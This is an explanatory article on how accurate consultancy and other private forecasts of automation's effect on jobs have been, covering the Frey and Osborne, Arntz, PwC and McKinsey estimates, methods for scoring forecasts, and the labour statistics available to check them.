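# The track record of management consultancy forecasts about automation and employment

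## What the forecasts claim and how they can be checked

Since about 2010, management consultancies and other private forecasters have published hundreds of estimates of how many jobs automation will destroy, how many it will create and how much output it will add. Automation here covers industrial robots, ordinary software and artificial intelligence (AI). The estimates usually reach the public as a single number, such as 800 million jobs by 2030 or 47% of American employment. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so data can partly settle how accurate those estimates were. But the numbers measure different things, and much of the argument about them comes from checking a number against the wrong statistic.

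### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the figures come from four sorts of organisation. Management consultancies, such as McKinsey, BCG, PwC, Deloitte and Accenture, sell advice to other organisations. McKinsey publishes its forecasts through a research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI). MGI's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) states that the firm's partners pay for its research and that no business or government commissions it. Analyst firms, of which Gartner and Forrester are the best known, sell research on technology markets to companies that buy or make technology. Industry associations represent a trade. The International Federation of Robotics, for example, publishes figures on the jobs that robots create. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, surveys employers about their expectations. The survey for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* drew answers from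 more than 1,000 employers with 14.1 million workers in 55 economies.

Academics and public bodies also publish forecasts, and commercial and academic forecasters use each other's numbers. The political scientist Wolters (2020) traced some of these links in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*. A study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, the origin of the 47% figure, had been cited more than 5,000 times by January 2020, including in reports by McKinsey and the World Bank. A Brookings Institution report on American jobs in turn used MGI's estimates.

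Consultancy forecasts are widely quoted partly because official statisticians offer nothing comparable. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead, but its projections combine the effects of technology with those of population growth and rising demand. Anyone who wants an estimate of how many jobs automation will eliminate in a given country by a given date has to go to a private forecaster.

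### The 2018 table

In January 2018, MIT Technology Review tried to collect all these predictions in *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs*. Ten of its 18 rows appear below, with the figures rounded. An asterisk marks a number that the magazine calculated from a percentage.

| Date | Where | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | World | 1.8 million | 2.3 million | Gartner |
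| 2020 | 15 countries | 7.1 million | 2 million | World Economic Forum |
| 2021 | World | – | 1.9–3.5 million | International Federation of Robotics |
| 2025 | US | 3.4 million | – | ScienceAlert |
| 2025 | US | 24.2 million* | 13.6 million* | Forrester |
| 2030 | World | 400–800 million | 555–890 million | McKinsey |
| 2030 | World | 2 billion | – | Thomas Frey, a futurist |
| 2030 | US | 58.2 million* | – | PwC |
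| 2035 | US | 80 million | – | Bank of England |
| None | US | 13.6 million* | – | OECD |

The forecasts in the table are hard to reconcile. Two forecasts for the United States in 2025 differ by a factor of seven. For 2020, Gartner expected a quarter as many job losses worldwide as the World Economic Forum expected in fifteen countries. The magazine concluded that "we have no idea how many jobs will actually be lost".

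That comment is fair about the headline numbers, but the table exaggerates the disagreement. The magazine introduced some of the spread and all of the false precision. Its PwC entry of 58,164,320 jobs is exactly 38% of 153,064,000; PwC had published the 38%, as the share of jobs at high risk. The McKinsey row leaves out the lower half of MGI's range. MGI's scenarios for 2030 ran from 10 million to 800 million displaced workers, with a midpoint of 400 million, and the table includes only the range from 400 million to 800 million.

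The rows measure different things. Gartner counted jobs that would disappear by a date, PwC counted jobs that a model rated as at risk, and the OECD figure has no date. The magazine removed the Oxford study at its authors' request, on the grounds that it gives neither a job-loss figure nor a timescale. By that standard, it should also have removed the undated rows.

### Four claims that readers confuse

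Forecasters make claims about technical potential, displacement, net employment, and changes in what a job consists of. The business news site Quartz mixed these kinds of claim in 2017 when it ranked five predictions on one scale of "doom". Its 47% figure was the share of jobs at high risk, its 7% figure was the loss after counting new jobs, and its 5% figure was the share of occupations that existing technology could take over completely. In two headings, Quartz wrote that jobs "will be replaced" when researchers had only rated them as automatable.

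Technical potential is the share of working hours that a given technology could take over, regardless of cost or whether anyone adopts it. In November 2025, McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* put it at 57% of US work hours, 44% for software agents and 13% for robots, including technology that had only worked in a laboratory. The institute added that this was "not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption might take decades. Employment statistics can't test an estimate like this, because it could be correct even if people were still working every one of those hours in 2040. The proper test is to give existing systems a sample of the tasks and count how many they complete as well as a competent worker would. Studies of "exposure", the overlap between an occupation's tasks and what a technology can do, should be tested the same way.

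Displacement is the work or jobs lost to automation, without subtracting any new ones. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* forecasts displacement equivalent to 10.4 million jobs. Checking that forecast directly requires a count of job losses by cause. The best US count was a federal series on mass layoffs, which recorded a reason for each event, with automation among the options. Spending cuts ended the series in 2013, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoff Statistics*. In the first quarter of 2012, automation accounted for 3 of 1,290 layoff events and 626 of 245,901 separations, about a quarter of one per cent, according to the table *Reason for layoff*. For another 216 events, the employer refused to give a reason or did not know it.

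Data on displaced workers provide weaker evidence for checking the forecasts, because the survey does not list automation as a separate cause of job loss. *Worker Displacement* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) counted 3.3 million people who, between January 2023 and December 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. This was 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) lists the survey's causes as a workplace that closed or moved, insufficient work, and an abolished position or shift. A clerk whose work went to software would probably be counted in the last category, along with people who lost their jobs in ordinary reorganisations.

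Employers give conflicting accounts of how many layoffs are due to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US companies announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510. Companies attributed 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. In New York, the form on which employers give notice of a mass layoff has included a question since March 2025 about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed the form in roughly the first year, and none reported an AI-related layoff, according to the National Law Review. The two counts cover different periods and places, but companies probably also have some reason to mention AI when telling investors they are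 reorganising around it, and some reason to leave it off a state form. Neither count includes jobs that disappear because nobody replaces a worker who leaves.

Legislators have noticed the gap. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require employers to report each year on AI and jobs, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in late July (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). A US Senate bill of November 2025 would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish such data nationally (National Law Review, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). California has announced a tracker based on unemployment insurance claims (Workplace Privacy Report, *AI in the Empire State*, 2026).

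The net employment effect of a technology is the number of jobs created because of it minus the number lost to it. The World Economic Forum's widely quoted figures for 2030, 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced, do not isolate this effect. The announcement carried in Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) lists demographic shifts, geoeconomic tensions and economic pressures as drivers alongside technology, so the balance of 78 million includes their effects too. Total employment is the closest statistic to a net claim, but it has to be compared with what employment would have been without the technology. Gains are also harder to trace than losses. MIT News' *Does technology help or hurt employment* reported that until recently scholars could mostly quantify only the jobs that technology removed. The new research it described estimated that about 60% of US jobs are in types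 of work that have appeared since 1940.

Finally, a forecaster may claim that jobs will change but not disappear. In the BCG article *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape 50% to 55% of US jobs within two to three years. They count a job as reshaped if AI materially changes how people do the work, even if the job remains. Layoff and employment figures can't be used to check this forecast, but repeated surveys of how people in the same occupations spend their hours could be, provided someone first decided how much change is "material". BCG's count is based on scores from a model, and it includes one group of roles solely because their automation potential is above 25%.

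A single publication can contain several of these claims. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* puts the technical potential for automation at about half of all work activities, and estimates that 10 million to 800 million full-time equivalents could be displaced by 2030. It estimates new demand for labour at 555 million to 890 million, much of it from rising incomes and ageing populations. It also says that machines could do at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. Fortune's headline in November 2017 used the 800 million figure.

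### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a forecaster writes in 2016 that automation will eliminate 10 million jobs in some country by 2026, and total employment then rises by 5 million. The forecast was wrong if the forecaster meant that employment would fall, but it could still be right if the forecaster meant gross displacement, since 10 million jobs may have gone while 15 million others appeared. An American government commission drew this distinction sixty years ago when it wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" (quoted in Autor, 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*).

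Monthly US labour market totals would look much the same whether or not job losses of this size were under way. The *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026) reports that US employers hired 5.3 million people in June 2026 and that 5.3 million left or lost a job, 1.8 million of them through layoffs and discharges. The net change in payrolls is much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a gain of 162,000 for August. Forrester's 10.4 million lost jobs, spread evenly over five years, would come to about 173,000 a month, which is more than August's entire net gain but only about a tenth of monthly layoffs and discharges and 3% of all separations.

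People who want to debunk the forecasts often mistake an estimate of jobs at risk for a prediction of job losses. *Oops The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this mistake in its title. Frey and Osborne had estimated the share of jobs at risk, which job growth after 2013 cannot refute. ITIF also ran a better test by checking whether occupations with higher risk scores went on to lose more jobs.

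The counterfactual problem can mislead critics, but it also protects forecasters. If a displacement forecast seems to have failed, its defenders can reply that the losses happened and new jobs concealed them. The best available check is to compare the growth of individual occupations with their own past growth. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for occupations that writers on automation had singled out as vulnerable, comparing their growth in 2008–18 with their growth in 1999–2009 to look for a break in the trend. However, a past trend shows only imperfectly what would have happened without the technology. If automated warehouses make online shopping cheaper, shoppers buy more, and the number of warehouse workers can rise even though each warehouse needs fewer of them.

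### How to score a forecast

Some claims can be checked because their target date has passed and a statistic exists for the quantity they predicted. Others are not yet due, and some are due but can't be checked. For example, a Gartner analyst predicted that by 2018 "robo-bosses" would supervise more than three million workers. A rival analyst later mocked the prediction in Horses for Sources' *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, but no statistical office counts robo-bosses, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

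Three numbers describe how well a forecast performed, provided its target date has passed and it can be checked. S is the level at the start, F is the forecast level, A is the actual level, and B is the level given by a baseline forecast, a simple rival prediction such as "no change" or "the past trend continues".

- Signed error = F − A. A negative value means that the forecast was too low.
- Realised share = (A − S) / (F − S), the change that occurred divided by the change that the forecaster predicted.
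- Skill = 1 − |F − A| / |B − A|. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

In an invented example, a consultancy forecasts in 2015 that a country's 500,000 call-centre jobs will fall to 300,000 by 2025. The number had been falling by 3,000 a year, so the trend baseline for 2025 is 470,000. The table covers two possible outcomes.

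| | Actual level 460,000 | Actual level 340,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | −160,000 | −40,000 |
| Realised share | 20% | 80% |
| Skill against "no change" | −3 | 0.75 |
| Skill against the trend | −15 | 0.69 |

With 460,000 jobs left, the forecast had the right direction but was far less accurate than assuming no change, and it compared even worse with extending the trend. With 340,000 left, it overstated the fall but was still well worth having. Measured against a forecast of no change, skill equals 1 − |1 − r| / |r|, where r is the share of the predicted change that occurred. Skill is above zero only when r is more than one half, so if less than half of the predicted change occurs, predicting no change would have been more accurate.

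When the baseline is nearly right, the denominator of the skill score is close to zero and the score drops sharply, as with the −15, so it should be read alongside the signed error. If the baseline is exactly right, skill is undefined.

Forrester has already checked one of its own forecasts in this way. In 2015 it projected that a million US business-to-business salespeople would lose their jobs to online self-service by 2020. Forrester's *Why Automation May Not Mean Workforce Reductions* reports 158,000 more such jobs in 2020 than in 2012. The realised share is about −16%, and the skill against "no change" is about −6.3. The comparison is inexact because the forecast was for jobs displaced and the count is net, but Forrester accepted the result as a miss.

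### Words that take a claim out of scoring

Many published figures are worded too loosely to be scored. "Could" is compatible with every outcome, including no change at all. "Up to" sets a ceiling, which only a larger number can refute. "At risk" expresses a probability, often without a date. Frey and Osborne, for example, wrote of jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Wide ranges are also hard to refute. It is hard to imagine an outcome for 2030 that would contradict MGI's scenarios, which run from 10 million to 800 million, and MGI wrote in the same report that its intent was "not to forecast". Other figures depend on conditions. MGI's more recent estimate of $2.9 trillion a year in economic value by 2030 assumes that organisations prepare their people and redesign their workflows, so any shortfall could be attributed to their not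 having done so.

Publishers sometimes drop their own hedges. Emerson and colleagues write that jobs "will be reshaped" in their opening, but "could be reshaped" in their note on method. In the heading of *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026), Forrester refers to 6% of US jobs that "will be automated", but in the text it writes that AI "could account for 6% of total US job losses", which is a share of job losses rather than of jobs.

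A reasonable rule is to score any claim that its publisher somewhere states without hedging, with a number and a date. If the number is a range, the scorer uses the midpoint and notes separately whether the outcome fell inside the range. All other claims count as uncheckable, neither hits nor misses. The drawback is that the vaguest forecasters never have a miss recorded against them.

### Forecasts for 2030

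A forecast can be checked before it is due by estimating how much of the change should have happened by now and comparing that with the best statistic available. The estimate uses the forecaster's own adoption scenario if there is one, and otherwise assumes an even pace. Forrester's forecast of 10.4 million job losses, spread evenly from January 2026 to the end of 2030, implies about 1.9 million losses by the end of November 2026. The Challenger count of job cuts attributed to AI over those months is about 7% of that.

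This is weak evidence against the forecast. Announced cuts leave out attrition and many small employers, and Forrester's figure covers other automation besides AI. New technology also rarely spreads at a steady rate. MGI's 2017 model, as Wolters explains, used a Bass diffusion curve, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users influence one another, and then levels off. On average, products in the model reached half of their eventual adoption 5 to 16 years after they became economical. Such a model would therefore predict a slow first year. The pace the forecast now requires is more informative. To reach 10.4 million by the end of 2030, job losses would have to average about 209,000 a month, about sixteen times the monthly rate of AI-attributed cuts so far in 2026.

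### Famous forecasts are not a random sample

The best-known forecasts are remembered because they are quotable. A magazine that collects "every study we could find" mainly finds those that other journalists have already covered, and a prediction that automation will change employment very little over eight years attracts little coverage. Large predicted changes also leave more room for error than small ones. The best-known forecasts will therefore tend to have a lower hit rate than all the forecasts these firms have published, but nobody has a full list from which to calculate the overall rate.

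The well-known cases are also not independent of one another. Estimates for Germany, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom applied Frey and Osborne's scores to local employment, and those scores are based on expert judgements about just 70 occupations. If the judgements were wrong, all of these estimates are wrong for the same reason and should not be counted as separate failures. A poor record among older forecasts also does not show that the newer ones will fail. Autor, who is not an alarmist, conceded that past interactions between automation and employment cannot settle how machines with much greater capabilities will affect employment.

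## Estimates of jobs at risk built from occupations and tasks

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of jobs in the United States were at risk of automation. The researchers judged, one occupation at a time, whether a computer could do the work, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the whole American labour market. Other economists and consultants have since reused the resulting scores, and their totals for the United States range from 9% to 47%. The gap comes almost entirely from how each team used the scores, rather than from different views of technology.

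### From hand labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne took their occupations from O*NET, an online service of the US Department of Labor. According to PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), machine-learning experts labelled a sample of these occupations by hand as either automatable or not. The sample contained 70 occupations, about a tenth of the total, and many national estimates depend on it.

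Frey and Osborne then trained a Gaussian process classifier on the labelled occupations. The classifier compares each unlabelled occupation with the labelled ones, using a standard set of features. An occupation scores near 1 if it closely resembles those that the experts marked as automatable, near 0 if it resembles the others, and somewhere in the middle if it is between the two groups or unlike both. This gave a "probability of computerisation" for 702 occupations.

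Finally, Frey and Osborne added up employment in every occupation with a score of 70% or more, which came to 47% of US employment. Each occupation has a single score, so an occupation with a million workers adds a million high-risk jobs if its score is 71% and none if its score is 69%.

A probability of 0.9 means roughly that the experts would probably have called the occupation automatable if they had looked at it. It does not mean that nine in ten of its workers will lose their jobs, or that any one of them has a 90% chance of doing so. The classifier also uses no data on wages, the price of machines or how quickly employers buy them. The date does not come from the model either. PwC turned Frey and Osborne's loose "decade or two" into the early 2030s and assumed the same date for its own figures.

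Applying the same scores to British employment gives an estimate of about 35% of jobs at risk. This shortcut is reasonable only if people with the same job title do much the same work in both countries.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued that scoring whole occupations probably overstates the risk of automation, because even high-risk occupations often include a good deal of work that is hard to automate. They also doubted that people with the same job title do the same work, even within one country. One bookkeeper might spend the day typing in invoices while another spends most of it explaining the accounts to clients. Software might take over the first job and leave the second largely intact, but an occupation-level score assigns both the same risk.

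Arntz and colleagues used the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), an OECD survey that asks individual workers what they do in their jobs. PwC describes in a technical annex how the survey was combined with Frey and Osborne's scores for 702 American occupations. The survey records only a broad occupational group for each worker, and one group can cover many of those occupations. Arntz and colleagues therefore copied each worker's record once for every occupation the worker might have, and gave each worker's copies weights that added up to one.

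The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the Frey and Osborne score from the survey data. They used the prediction errors to adjust the weights, refitted the model, and repeated the two steps. This gave every worker in the survey an individual predicted score, so the researchers could count the people above 70%.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* estimates that an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries are at risk of automation, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. Its estimate for the United States is also 9%, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

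Arntz and colleagues built their model to predict Frey and Osborne's scores, so any mistake in the original labels carried over. They added information about how workers within an occupation differ, but did not ask anybody to judge which tasks a computer could perform. Many readers mistakenly took their study as a second opinion on what machines can do.

### Why PwC rejected the 9%

PwC found it surprising that two estimates based on the same scores differed by a factor of five. It repeated the procedure behind the lower estimate with the same survey data and scores, and got the same result. It then ran the procedure several more times with different sets of predictive features. As the features improved and the model fitted better, workers' scores spread out from the middle of the scale and more of them passed 70%. PwC concluded that the low count was "an artefact of their predictive model".

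PwC's replacement kept the repeated-fitting procedure only to set the weights and used a new classifier to produce the scores. The classifier used the tasks in each job and characteristics of the worker, such as education and training. PwC estimated that 38% of American jobs and 30% of British ones were at high risk.

| Estimate | What receives a score | US jobs at high risk | UK jobs at high risk |
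|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupation | 47% | about 35% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual worker's job | 9% | 10% |
| PwC, 2017 | Individual worker's job | 38% | 30% |

The spread of risk scores helps explain the disagreement, because it affects how many jobs exceed a cut-off. If risk scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut-off of 0.7 is two standard deviations above the mean, and about 2% of jobs exceed it. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the cut-off is only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and about 21% of jobs exceed it, although the average risk is the same.

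A weak predictive model narrows the spread of scores in this way because, with little useful information about a worker, it predicts a score close to the average. In a simple linear regression, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the real scores multiplied by the square root of R², the share of the variation that the model explains. The table applies this formula to scores with a true standard deviation of 0.25.

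| Share of variation explained (R²) | Standard deviation of predictions | Jobs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 21% |
| 64% | 0.20 | 16% |
| 36% | 0.15 | 9% |
| 16% | 0.10 | 2% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because Arntz and colleagues used a different type of regression and real scores don't follow a neat bell curve. But the percentages show that a researcher could get 9% with worse data or 21% with better data from the same underlying risks.

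So PwC had found a weakness in the 9% estimate but had not shown that 38% was right. PwC judged its models by how well they predicted scores that came from Frey and Osborne, and a model that predicted those scores perfectly would return the occupation-based total, which Arntz and colleagues had set out to correct. If the two bookkeepers do different work, a good model should give them different scores, and it will then fit the single score for "bookkeeper" rather badly. A poor fit may mean that the model is missing something or that workers in the same occupation differ. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the experts labelled occupations rather than individual workers' jobs.

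The choice of 70% as the cut-off matters as much as the spread. PwC sensibly adopted it to make its results comparable with earlier ones, but nothing in the labour market changes at that point. According to an Economist article reposted by beSpacific, a later OECD working paper put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at 70% or more, and another 32% between 50% and 70%. With a 50% cut-off, the same study would have reported 46% of jobs at risk and seemed to confirm Frey and Osborne's estimate, which its 14% figure seemed to contradict.

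### What moves a job's score

PwC's classifier rated 56% of British jobs in transport and storage as high-risk, 46% in manufacturing and 44% in wholesale and retail, but only 17% in health and social work. PwC found that retail and health had a broadly similar mix of tasks, and that the gap between them came mainly from what the jobs required of workers, above all in education. A third of the health workers had degrees, against 15% in retail.

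PwC put 61% of US finance and insurance jobs at high risk, compared with 32% in the UK, and attributed the difference to better-educated staff in the City of London and more routine retail banking in America. In Japan, only about 25% of wholesale and retail jobs were at high risk. PwC suggested this was partly because Japanese sales workers spend more of their time on planning and organising and are far more likely to need further training. They were also more likely to say they felt challenged at work, by 65% to 8%.

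The link between more schooling and lower risk is partly plausible. Employers often ask for a degree because the work is varied and hard to specify in advance, which has usually made it harder to automate. But a worker's schooling is at best indirect evidence of whether a machine can do the job. An employer can buy software to process claims whether or not its clerks have degrees. The pattern also comes from labels that experts assigned in 2013, so the low scores for graduates' jobs (12% at high risk in Britain, against 46% for people with the least schooling) are reliable only if those experts were right about which work would be hard to computerise.

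The ranking of countries is only slightly more consistent across studies than the estimated share of jobs at risk. PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?* (2018) extended the firm's analysis to 29 countries, with estimates ranging from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia. Austria ranked above South Korea, as it had for Arntz and colleagues, even though PwC's figure for South Korea was more than three times theirs. But PwC rated American jobs as clearly riskier than British ones, while Arntz and colleagues had put Britain one percentage point higher.

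### PwC's three waves

The 2018 study also divided the period to the mid-2030s into three overlapping waves of automation. PwC expected the "algorithm wave", which covered simple calculation and the analysis of structured data, such as credit scoring, to mature by the early 2020s. The "augmentation wave", due by the late 2020s, would automate repeatable clerical tasks and bring robots that move goods around warehouses. The "autonomy wave" would bring driverless vehicles and machines that could do manual work in unpredictable surroundings by the mid-2030s.

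PwC's press release for the study, *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust to future waves* (2018), gives the cumulative share of jobs at risk in each wave, as a median across the 29 countries.

| Wave | All workers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to the early 2020s | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Augmentation, to the late 2020s | 19% | 23% | 16% |
| Autonomy, by the mid-2030s | 30% | 26% | 34% |

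Women face more risk in the early waves because more of them do clerical work, but men face more once machines can drive and build. PwC rounded the middle figure to 20% in the text of the study.

The estimates are hard to check even for the early 2020s, which are over, because the percentages measure jobs at high risk, not jobs lost. John Hawksworth, PwC's chief economist at the time, who co-wrote the study, said in the press release that the estimates mainly reflected technical feasibility and that actual automation might be lower. He also expected new jobs broadly to offset any losses in the long run.

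The method gives little reason to trust the timing. PwC again started with the Frey and Osborne labels and varied the scores for tasks and occupations across a range of scenarios. It then used results from its own model of AI's effect on the economy to spread the risk over the years from 2018 to 2037. The technical annex describes no comparison between this schedule and the past spread of any technology. PwC warned that the results were not "precise point estimates for particular future years", which seems right. Without the dates, the forecast still predicts an order, with data analysis automated first, routine office work next and physical work last. That prediction can be tested, because machines might master some kinds of work well before or after their turn.

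### McKinsey's model of working hours

PwC listed many reasons why employers might not automate a job that a machine could do. For example, wages might be too low to justify the investment, or it might be unclear who is liable when a driverless lorry crashes. But PwC left all of these reasons out of its estimates. McKinsey Global Institute tried to include costs and delays in its calculation. It also added up hours of work, whereas the earlier studies had counted jobs.

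In *A future that works* (January 2017), MGI broke occupations down into the activities people perform and judged whether technology already demonstrated could do each one. It estimated from these judgments that about half of all work activities are technically automatable.

This estimate is an average over activities, so it does not depend on a cut-off, but MGI's figures for occupations do. Machines could do all of the activities in fewer than 5% of occupations, and at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. A journalist could make a story based on this analysis reassuring or alarming by choosing which figure to report.

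MGI next estimated how much of that potential employers would use by 2030. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (December 2017) took account of the cost of developing and installing the technology, local wages and the supply of workers, benefits other than saved labour, and acceptance by regulators and the public. High wages strengthen the case for automation, so in the midpoint scenario it displaces 26% of current work in Japan but only 9% in India.

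MGI modelled 46 countries and estimated displacement at between almost none and 30% of hours, depending on the assumed speed of adoption. It mostly used the midpoint of 15%.

| By 2030 | Slowest adoption | Midpoint | Fastest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours displaced | almost 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Full-time equivalents displaced | 10 million | 400 million | 800 million |
| Workers who need a new occupational category | under 10 million | 75 million | 375 million |

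The second row is the 15% in the first row multiplied by the 2.66 billion workers MGI expected in 2030, which gives 400 million. A full-time equivalent is therefore an amount of working time and need not correspond to a person. If software took over 15% of the hours in every job in the world, MGI's method would count 400 million displaced full-time equivalents, although every worker might still be employed.

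MGI acknowledged in a footnote that "jobs" was shorthand for full-time equivalents, and noted that employment in an occupation may not decline even after machines take over some of its tasks. Elsewhere in the same summary, however, it wrote that between 400 million and 800 million "individuals" could be displaced and need to find new jobs. It did not explain how it converted hours of work into people. It also left out the slowest scenario, so MIT Technology Review was following MGI's own wording when it put only the upper half of the range in its table.

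The last row of the table comes from comparing job losses with new demand for labour. MGI sorted occupations into 58 categories and estimated how many displaced workers could find new work within their own category and how many would have to move to another. Between the midpoint and the fastest scenario, displacement doubles, but the number of workers who must change category grows fivefold, from 75 million to 375 million. This is another threshold effect, because workers need to leave a category only when losses there exceed new openings. A modest error in the speed of adoption could therefore produce a very large error in the number of workers who need retraining.

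Rising incomes, chiefly in developing countries, accounted for 300 million to 365 million of the 555 million to 890 million full-time equivalents of new demand. Most of the rest came from care for ageing populations, spending on technology, construction and energy. Current trends alone accounted for 390 million to 590 million of the total. The other 165 million to 300 million depended on choices not yet made, such as building more infrastructure or paying for childcare and cleaning that families now do themselves. The low end of the trend range is just short of the 400 million displaced at the midpoint.

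MGI compared its midpoint scenario with the great movements of workers out of farming and manufacturing, but the scenario looks less dramatic when expressed as productivity growth. In its model of the wider economy, MGI assumed that firms would produce the same output with fewer workers. Producing the same output with 15% fewer hours raises output per hour by about 18%, or roughly 1.2% a year over the 14 years from 2016 to 2030, which is unremarkable for a rich country. The fastest scenario implies about 2.6% a year, which would be a boom by recent standards. Automation might therefore displace 400 million full-time equivalents without producing unusual productivity figures, provided that it replaced older sources of growth rather than adding to them.

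### Whether the range can be wrong

MGI said it did not intend to forecast, and that fairly describes how it used the model. A government that wants to know whether its training budget would be enough under rapid automation needs a scenario of rapid automation, which can be useful even if the future turns out differently.

As a prediction, though, the range can in practice be wrong only if machines take over more than 30% of hours by 2030. A reader who had seen only the estimate of technical potential might have guessed that machines would take over between zero and half of all hours. The analysis of costs, wages and adoption lowers the upper limit to 30% and leaves the lower limit at zero.

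MGI could have made a wide range informative by attaching probabilities to it. If it had said it was 80% confident of a figure between 5% and 20%, an outcome of 2% or 25% would have counted against the forecast, and readers could have checked over many such forecasts whether its confidence was justified. Without probabilities, readers cannot tell whether MGI thought the slowest scenario was nearly impossible or quite likely. The midpoint between the two extremes does not help much, because MGI did not present it as the most likely outcome.

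The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) built most of its tables on the midpoint, so it should expect readers to treat that number as its central estimate. The midpoint is hard to check because there is no count of hours lost to automation, but the model's more detailed results are easier to test. MGI expected office support, cashier and assembly-line jobs to decline in advanced economies by 2030 and health care employment to grow. National statistics cover these occupations every year, so they could show that this part of the model is wrong well before 2030.

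## Forecasts of how fast the technology would improve

Estimates of how many jobs are at risk depend on a judgement about what machines can do, or will be able to do by some date. Frey and Osborne's experts made that judgement when they labelled 70 occupations, and MGI made it when it rated work activities as automatable. These judgements are now among the easier parts of the forecasts to check. Machines have improved at language and reasoning much faster than the forecasters expected, while driverless vehicles have spread more slowly.

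### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne identified three "engineering bottlenecks", groups of abilities that they expected computers to lack for another decade or two. Perception and manipulation covered handling irregular objects and working in cramped or cluttered places. Creative intelligence meant producing new and valuable ideas, and social intelligence covered negotiating, persuading and caring for people. Their classifier used nine O*NET ratings of how much each occupation needs such abilities, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. An occupation therefore scored low for automation risk mainly because it demanded a lot of dexterity, originality or social skill.

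The forecast that physical tasks would limit automation has held up best. A November 2025 McKinsey Global Institute report divided US working hours by whether they need physical abilities and whether existing technology could automate them. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| US working hours, 2024 | Automatable | Not automatable | Share of the row that is automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
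| Non-physical work | 44% | 21% | 68% |
| Physical work | 13% | 22% | 37% |

Humanoid robots show why the second row is so low. Most can work untethered for only two to four hours per charge, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. An advanced, safe model costs $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and the price would have to fall to roughly $20,000 to $50,000 before employers bought them in large numbers. Dexterity also remains a problem, as Frey and Osborne expected.

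The assumption that creative work would be hard to automate has held up much worse. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study treated originality as a barrier to automation, so its classifier rated authors, graphic designers and software developers among the safest occupations. By late 2026, AI systems write fluent prose, produce working software and find new mathematical proofs. The low risk scores for creative occupations now look like the weakest part of the study.

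Progress in social intelligence is harder to forecast. About 32% of US working hours require social and emotional abilities, and the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) rates 28% of those hours as automatable, compared with 71% of all other hours. But MGI's assessment describes the technology of 2024, and conversational AI has improved a great deal since then. Some of this work also needs a human for reasons unrelated to skill. For example, a patient may want a nurse to deliver bad news even if software could word it better.

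### How a date for a capability becomes a date for a job

Frey and Osborne asked what computers could do in general. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) built a more detailed model, which needs a separate forecast for each capability. According to MGI's glossary, the researchers split about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities and identified the capabilities each activity needs, based on how people perform it now. They then compared the level of human proficiency each activity requires with what machines can do.

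A machine can take over an activity only when it has all the capabilities the activity requires, so the date for the activity is the date the last capability arrives. For example, answering a customer's complaint might require understanding language, reasoning about the contract and sensing how angry the customer is. If a forecaster expects these capabilities in 2025, 2030 and 2045, the forecast date for the whole activity is 2045. If language understanding arrives five years early, that date stays the same. If emotional sensing arrives 20 years early, in 2025, software can answer complaints in 2030, only 15 years early, because reasoning is now the last capability to arrive.

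Large errors about a single capability can stay hidden for a long time, because they affect the forecast only for occupations where that capability was the missing one. But if the forecaster thought a whole group of occupations already had everything else they needed, predicting that capability much too early can make the forecast automation dates too early for the whole group.

MGI revised its dates for individual capabilities in 2023, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had appeared. Deseret News reported that MGI now expected technology to match the best quarter of people in creativity, language, and social and emotional reasoning 20 to 25 years earlier than it had estimated in 2017. Even if a new date was as early as 2023, the 2017 estimate would have been 2043 or later.

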